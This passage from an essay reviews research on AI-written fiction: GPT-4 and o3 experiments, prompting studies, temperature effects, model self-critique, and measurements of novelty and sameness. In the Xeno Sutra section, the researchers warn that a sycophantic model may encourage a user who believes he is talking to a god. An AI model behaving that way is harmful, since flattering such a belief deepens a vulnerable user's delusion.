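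The computer scientist Daniela Rus and the novelist Joanna Scott recently took the opposing view in their introduction to *Artful Intelligence*, the fall 2026 issue of *Dædalus*. They grant that AI can imitate genre, voice, structure, emotion and "even surprise", but write that "generation is not imagination". For the issue, they invited eight writers to imagine life with AI and paired each story with a response from a scholar or practitioner. They also included "The Last Hours", an AI-generated story about Turing.

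They therefore concede the one criterion that Shanahan and Clarke never assessed, but still withhold the higher praise. The slogan draws a distinction without explaining how to detect it in a text. Rus and Scott seem aware of this difficulty, since they ask where readers should "locate intention, originality, style, or responsibility" and call for better ways of reading machine-generated work. Close reading, as Shanahan and Clarke practised it, is one candidate.

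The columnist D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, quotes the introduction and thinks even Rus and Scott give the machine too much credit. People supplied the prompts, an essay to draw on and a passage by E. M. Forster, and the journal's staff and contributors commented on the drafts. D'Ammassa considers the AI systems tools in this process, not participants, and calls the story "dross". Its narrator begins by saying it is "Not a keeper of stories, not a guardian of memory", which is oddly close to ChatGPT's 2023 line about Effie, "not the housemaid, not the caretaker".

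### The Xeno Sutra

Shanahan returned to these questions in 2025, when he studied the fictional "Xeno Sutra" with Tara Das, an independent researcher, and Robert Thurman, a scholar of Buddhism. OpenAI's o3 model wrote its twelve verses during a conversation of 29 turns and about 13,700 words. Shanahan began with the philosophy of consciousness, moved on to role-play, and invited the model to play "the being it wants to become". He then had this character meet Maitreya, the future Buddha, and asked it to recite a text of "such linguistic invention and alien beauty" that nobody alive could fully grasp it.

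Shanahan and colleagues read the result as closely as Shanahan and Clarke had read Effie's story. The sutra contains a four-syllable mantra and explains the syllables as a fracture, a mirror, lightning and a hush. Shanahan and colleagues interpret these as stages in a story about the mind: a division between self and world, reflection on it, a flash of insight, and silence. They also read the instruction "Choose none, read all" as a description of how developers train an LLM, because a model learns from its whole training text rather than from parts it selects.

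They conclude that the sutra has meaning "in a non-trivial sense". At first they treat its value as more complex. They say some readers may benefit from such texts, but they liken this use of AI to a powerful mind-altering drug and warn that a sycophantic model may encourage a user who believes he is talking to a god. In the closing section, however, they conclude that the sutra has both meaning and value. They don't say whether these come from the model, the user, the writers of the training text or the readers, and so they avoid the objection from intention without answering it.

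They say o3 has no "true voice" behind the roles it plays, even though it was invited to become what it wanted to be, so they don't treat the sutra as showing what the model is really like. It plays a sage when a user prompts for one, and a different prompt would bring out a different character.

Shanahan and colleagues picked the sutra from four candidates, so it can't show how often o3 writes that well. The 2023 responses are better evidence of a model's consistency because they were unselected, and they include one that broke into stray capitals. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have generated four hundred sutras, and they recommend choosing one good example and savouring it like a truffle, which makes selection part of the human contribution.

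Unlike the earlier study, the later one checked for novelty. Shanahan and colleagues searched the web for 27 of the sutra's unusual phrases and found no trace of 21. "Hush that outlives" had seven hits, all in poetic contexts and from after o3's release. Other people had most likely been getting the phrase from o3 or similar models. If so, it may have been new when o3 first produced it, but it was already becoming a cliché.

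## What later experiments and text measurements show

### Who writes the prompt

Clarke told Nautilus in January 2024 that LLMs can produce exciting material, "but only through sustained engagement with a human" who writes sophisticated prompts and gives nuanced feedback. The study had only one user, so it could not test how the results would change with a different one. Testing Clarke's claim would require different people to prompt the same model.

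In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model that Shanahan used, with the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60. Six critics and literary scholars scored the results from 0 to 3. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about double GPT-4's score. GPT-4 scored 57% higher for originality of style and 45% higher for suitability for an anthology when it used Pron's titles instead of its own. Pron's scores hardly depended on who had supplied the title. He disliked GPT-4's titles, so he "tried to take them in completely different directions".

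It's surprising that a few words made so much difference, especially to style, which a title doesn't specify. But the percentages make the effect look larger than it was. GPT-4 averaged only 0.63 for originality of style in English and 0.36 in Spanish, so a 57% rise is a fraction of a point. The rise in overall creativity could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The experiment also compared a distinguished novelist's titles with a machine's, so it can't show whether he would have got better results than an ordinary person.

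*Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity* reports a more direct test, in two studies with 442 participants. In the first, people who wrote more original stories alone also wrote better ones with GPT-4o (β = .42). Such a coefficient usually means that someone one standard deviation above average when writing alone would be expected to be about 0.42 standard deviations above average with the model. The second study used different creative tasks and found similar coefficients for general creativity (.39) and intelligence (.35). So skill carries over to work with an LLM, as Clarke would expect, but we can't tell how from a correlation. The better writers may have prompted better, chosen better among the responses, or written more of the good sentences themselves.

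The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. AI help made the less creative writers' stories up to 26.6% better written, but didn't improve the more creative writers' work. This result is compatible with the later finding, though it seems to point the other way, because help can narrow a gap between writers without closing it. The roles were also different, since the AI supplied ideas for people to write up, whereas Shanahan supplied ideas for GPT-4 to write up.

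Good prompts may work partly because they contain good material. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) compares LLMs' writing with and without detailed content in the prompt, and concludes that all of them write poorly when the prompt lacks original content. The scores came from a trained model rather than from readers, but the conclusion fits the Effie fragments, where the lamb and the whale came from the prompts.

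*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most careful test of where a person should step in. It split story-writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some cases people did every stage, in others GPT-4 Turbo did, and in the rest a person took one role and the model did the others. The experiment produced 427 stories from 333 human contributors, and a separate group of 227 non-experts rated the stories' creativity on a seven-point scale.

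The all-AI stories had an average rating of 5.10, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. Adding a human planner made the stories more varied and kept ratings at the all-AI level. A human reviser also added variety but lowered the ratings. A human reviewer added much less variety than the planner did. The reviewer's job was the closest to Shanahan's when he sent drafts back with comments.

These results are evidence against the word "only" in Clarke's remark, at least for ordinary readers, who gave good ratings to stories that no human had guided beyond a writing prompt and fixed instructions. They are weaker evidence about experts, because the contributors were paid online volunteers with at most 20 minutes each, and none of them could take the model through nine versions of one paragraph. The tool may also matter independently of the user's skill. *NarrativeLoom* (2026) compares a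 specialised writing tool with a chatbot, and the tool's advantage was similar for novice and senior writers, although the four expert judges read only 20 pairs of stories.

### Whether temperature brings novelty

Shanahan and Clarke got their strangest and least intelligible language at a temperature of 1.4. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested whether temperature controls creativity. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. They collected 31 stories, and 36 non-expert judges each rated five of them. To rate novelty, the judges compared each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely word.

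Novelty rose by about 0.3 of a point on a five-point scale for each unit of temperature (β = .308), and the stories became harder to follow (β = .240). On that estimate, raising the temperature from 0.9 to 1.4, as Shanahan and Clarke did, would add only about 0.15 of a point to novelty. Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured the similarity of 100 stories at each temperature. Stories generated at higher temperatures mostly covered the same range as those generated at lower ones, so a high temperature seemed to make an unusual story quicker to find without making new kinds of story possible.

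This doesn't refute Shanahan and Clarke, because novelty could arise in different parts of the stories in the two experiments. The prompt "Write a story" left the plot open, and some judges counted a switch to fantasy as novel. The long prompt about Effie had already fixed the plot, character and style, so novelty had to come mainly from the wording. Peeperkorn and colleagues' fifty-token limit would also have excluded many of the unlikely tokens that GPT-4 could use at a temperature of 1.4.

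Later work suggests that a model's training limits what temperature can do. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared versions of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Stories from the version trained only to imitate example answers became less alike as the temperature rose. The versions with further training, including training on preferences between answers, barely changed. The range stops at 1.0, though, so it doesn't cover the settings where GPT-4's prose fell apart. (Marco and colleagues chose 1.0 for GPT-4 Turbo because higher values sometimes damaged its grammar.)

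Some evidence favors less predictable prose. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how uncertain a model is about each next word in professional stories and in its own continuations of them. The professionals' text had higher uncertainty, and text with higher uncertainty tended to get higher quality scores, though the gains shrank at the extremes. But a professional usually has a reason for choosing an unlikely word, and raising the temperature doesn't supply one.

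### Models as their own critics

Shanahan and Clarke didn't compare GPT-4's author-and-mentor text with drafts written without a mentor. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, made this kind of comparison with 100 science-fiction prompts and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote stories of about 300 words. GPT-4o scored each story from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as character depth and world-building. Averaged over the criteria, the scores were:

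| Method | How it works | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One model writes one draft | 3.54 |
| Teacher | A teacher advises and criticises student writers | 3.64 |
| Debate | Writers challenge each other's drafts | 3.74 |
| Discussion | Writers read each other's drafts and update their own | 3.84 |
| Blind review | Writers comment on each other's drafts, then revise privately | 4.00 |

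The teacher method, which most resembles the Mentor and Author, gained only a tenth of a point. Blind review did best. Li, Song and colleagues attribute this to private revision, which lets writers use criticism without repeatedly seeing each other's revisions and drifting towards the same story.

The comparison relies on GPT-4o's ratings. Nine students also rated stories, but only those from blind review, so there are no human ratings to compare that method with the others. The single agent had just one attempt, while the other methods ran for three rounds, so some of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

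A model may also be poor at judging the faults that matter most. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to find phrases that professional writers had marked in short passages. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 at finding phrases the writers considered novel, but only about 14 at finding phrases that didn't fit their context. Random selection scored about 10 and 2, respectively. This is a problem when a model is used as a critic as well as when it is used as a judge, because it won't suggest replacing an awkward phrase it has missed.

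Criticism between models looked less useful when people did the rating. In Li, Hu and colleagues' all-AI stories, two rounds of review and revision made no significant difference to creativity. Another LLM's analysis of the edits suggests this was because GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there, while human contributors more often cut or transformed parts of the story.

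Criticism may work better for choosing between drafts than for improving one. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind writing tool that can generate several candidates, have a model list the strengths and weaknesses of each, and keep the best. They report significantly better stories by their own evaluations, but also long waits. So there is reasonable evidence that some forms of self-critique raise scores, but little evidence that readers find the resulting fiction better.

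### New phrases and familiar stories

Shanahan and Clarke credited invented words such as "oblivinging" with both novelty and value. Saakyan and colleagues tested how often the two go together. They recruited 26 professional writers to do close readings of passages of about 400 words. Half the passages came from New Yorker fiction, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. These models' training text is public, unlike GPT-4's, so the researchers could measure how unusual each phrase was against it.

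The writers made 8,618 judgments, including those in a small follow-up. They counted a phrase as creative only if it was novel, made sense on its own and suited its context. Unusual phrases were more likely to qualify, but the writers still judged the most unusual quarter of phrases not creative about 91% of the time. Some of the best lines used ordinary word sequences, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". In the models' text, but not in the human text, more unusual phrases were less likely to suit their context.

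In the follow-up, four of the writers read five passages by GPT-5 and five by Claude 4.1. The odds that they judged one of the models' phrases creative were about half the odds for a human phrase. One GPT-5 character says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but an annotator thought it didn't work in context. Ten passages is a small sample, and New Yorker fiction is a high standard. Still, the result suggests that newness alone is weak evidence of creativity, so the case for "oblivinging" has to rest mostly on how well it fits.

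Phrase-by-phrase reading can't detect repetition across stories. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetition in 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each. They took 10,272 published human stories, inferred a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used LLMs to record 304 features of each story, such as whether it has subplots and whether its narrator explains the theme. A classifier using only narrative features, not stylistic ones, separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100.

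Russell and colleagues found that 81% of AI stories convey emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors, as Effie's hunched shoulder does, compared with 38% of human stories. The narrator explains the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories have no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. These models are newer than the one Shanahan used, so GPT-4 may not have had the same habits in 2023. But the figures show how a critic could reasonably admire a detail in one story and find it tiresome after a hundred.

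Russell and colleagues also report that human stories are rarer, meaning further from their nearest neighbours when every story is plotted by its features. A quarter of the human stories were among the rarest tenth of the collection, compared with 7% of the AI stories. This measure is somewhat biased against the AI stories, because the collection has five of them for every human one, which gives each AI story more chances of a close neighbour. Human stories were also about a fifth further from their own average than AI stories were from theirs, a measure that avoids much of this problem.

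Readers can't detect sameness from a single story. Li, Hu and colleagues give an example from two of their all-AI chains, which had the same prompt but no contact with each other. Both produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. A reader who saw either story alone might have found the idea touching and original, and would have needed to see both to suspect that the model tends to produce it.

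Margaret, too, might be a lucky invention or the sort of character GPT-4 usually adds at that point, and a close reading of her one appearance can't show which.

### How well models write now

Besides prompting, literary prose can now be produced by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the two methods in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For 30 of these authors, they then fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

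Readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. There were 28 readers with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the odds of choosing the AI excerpt over the human one, so a number above 1 favours the AI:

| Readers | Prompted: style match | Prompted: quality | Fine-tuned: style match | Fine-tuned: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
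| Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

The trained writers strongly rejected the prompted AI excerpts but preferred the fine-tuned ones. General readers preferred even the prompted ones for quality, though they agreed with each other very little. The choice of judges can therefore reverse the result, which helps explain why Pron easily beat GPT-4 with expert judges, while all-AI stories beat human ones with Li, Hu and colleagues' general readers.

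The experiment also limits the claim that results mirror prompting, because fine-tuning made a much larger difference here than anyone has shown for prompting. A better prompt might still have brought Shanahan closer to Banville's style. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author and removed many of the clichés and other habits that trained readers disliked. It also makes Shanahan and Clarke's worry about appropriating living authors much more serious.

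The pieces were short, and the human writers were imitating too, so the result doesn't show that a model can write a better novel than those writers can. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that LLMs of the time couldn't maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help.

D K and Hatzel tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a person, human annotators chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this came from only 11 sets of stories. In a much larger comparison, GPT-5 was the judge and chose the leading models' stories over the second human story in 93% of the cases where it was most confident.

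D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write a kind of average story, which can resemble many human stories more closely than those stories resemble each other. Telling the models to write stories as different as possible from all the earlier AI stories hardly helped.

The comparison measures similarity, not quality, and the models wrote without a user steering them. It doesn't include their successors, such as Claude Fable 5.2. A person may be able to make the writing more varied where a general request for difference could not. In Li, Hu and colleagues' experiment, stories were more varied when people planned them, even though GPT-4 Turbo did all the later writing and revising. Those planners were ordinary people with a few minutes to think of an idea, so a novelist who already had specific ideas, such as a lamb and a whale, might do even better.
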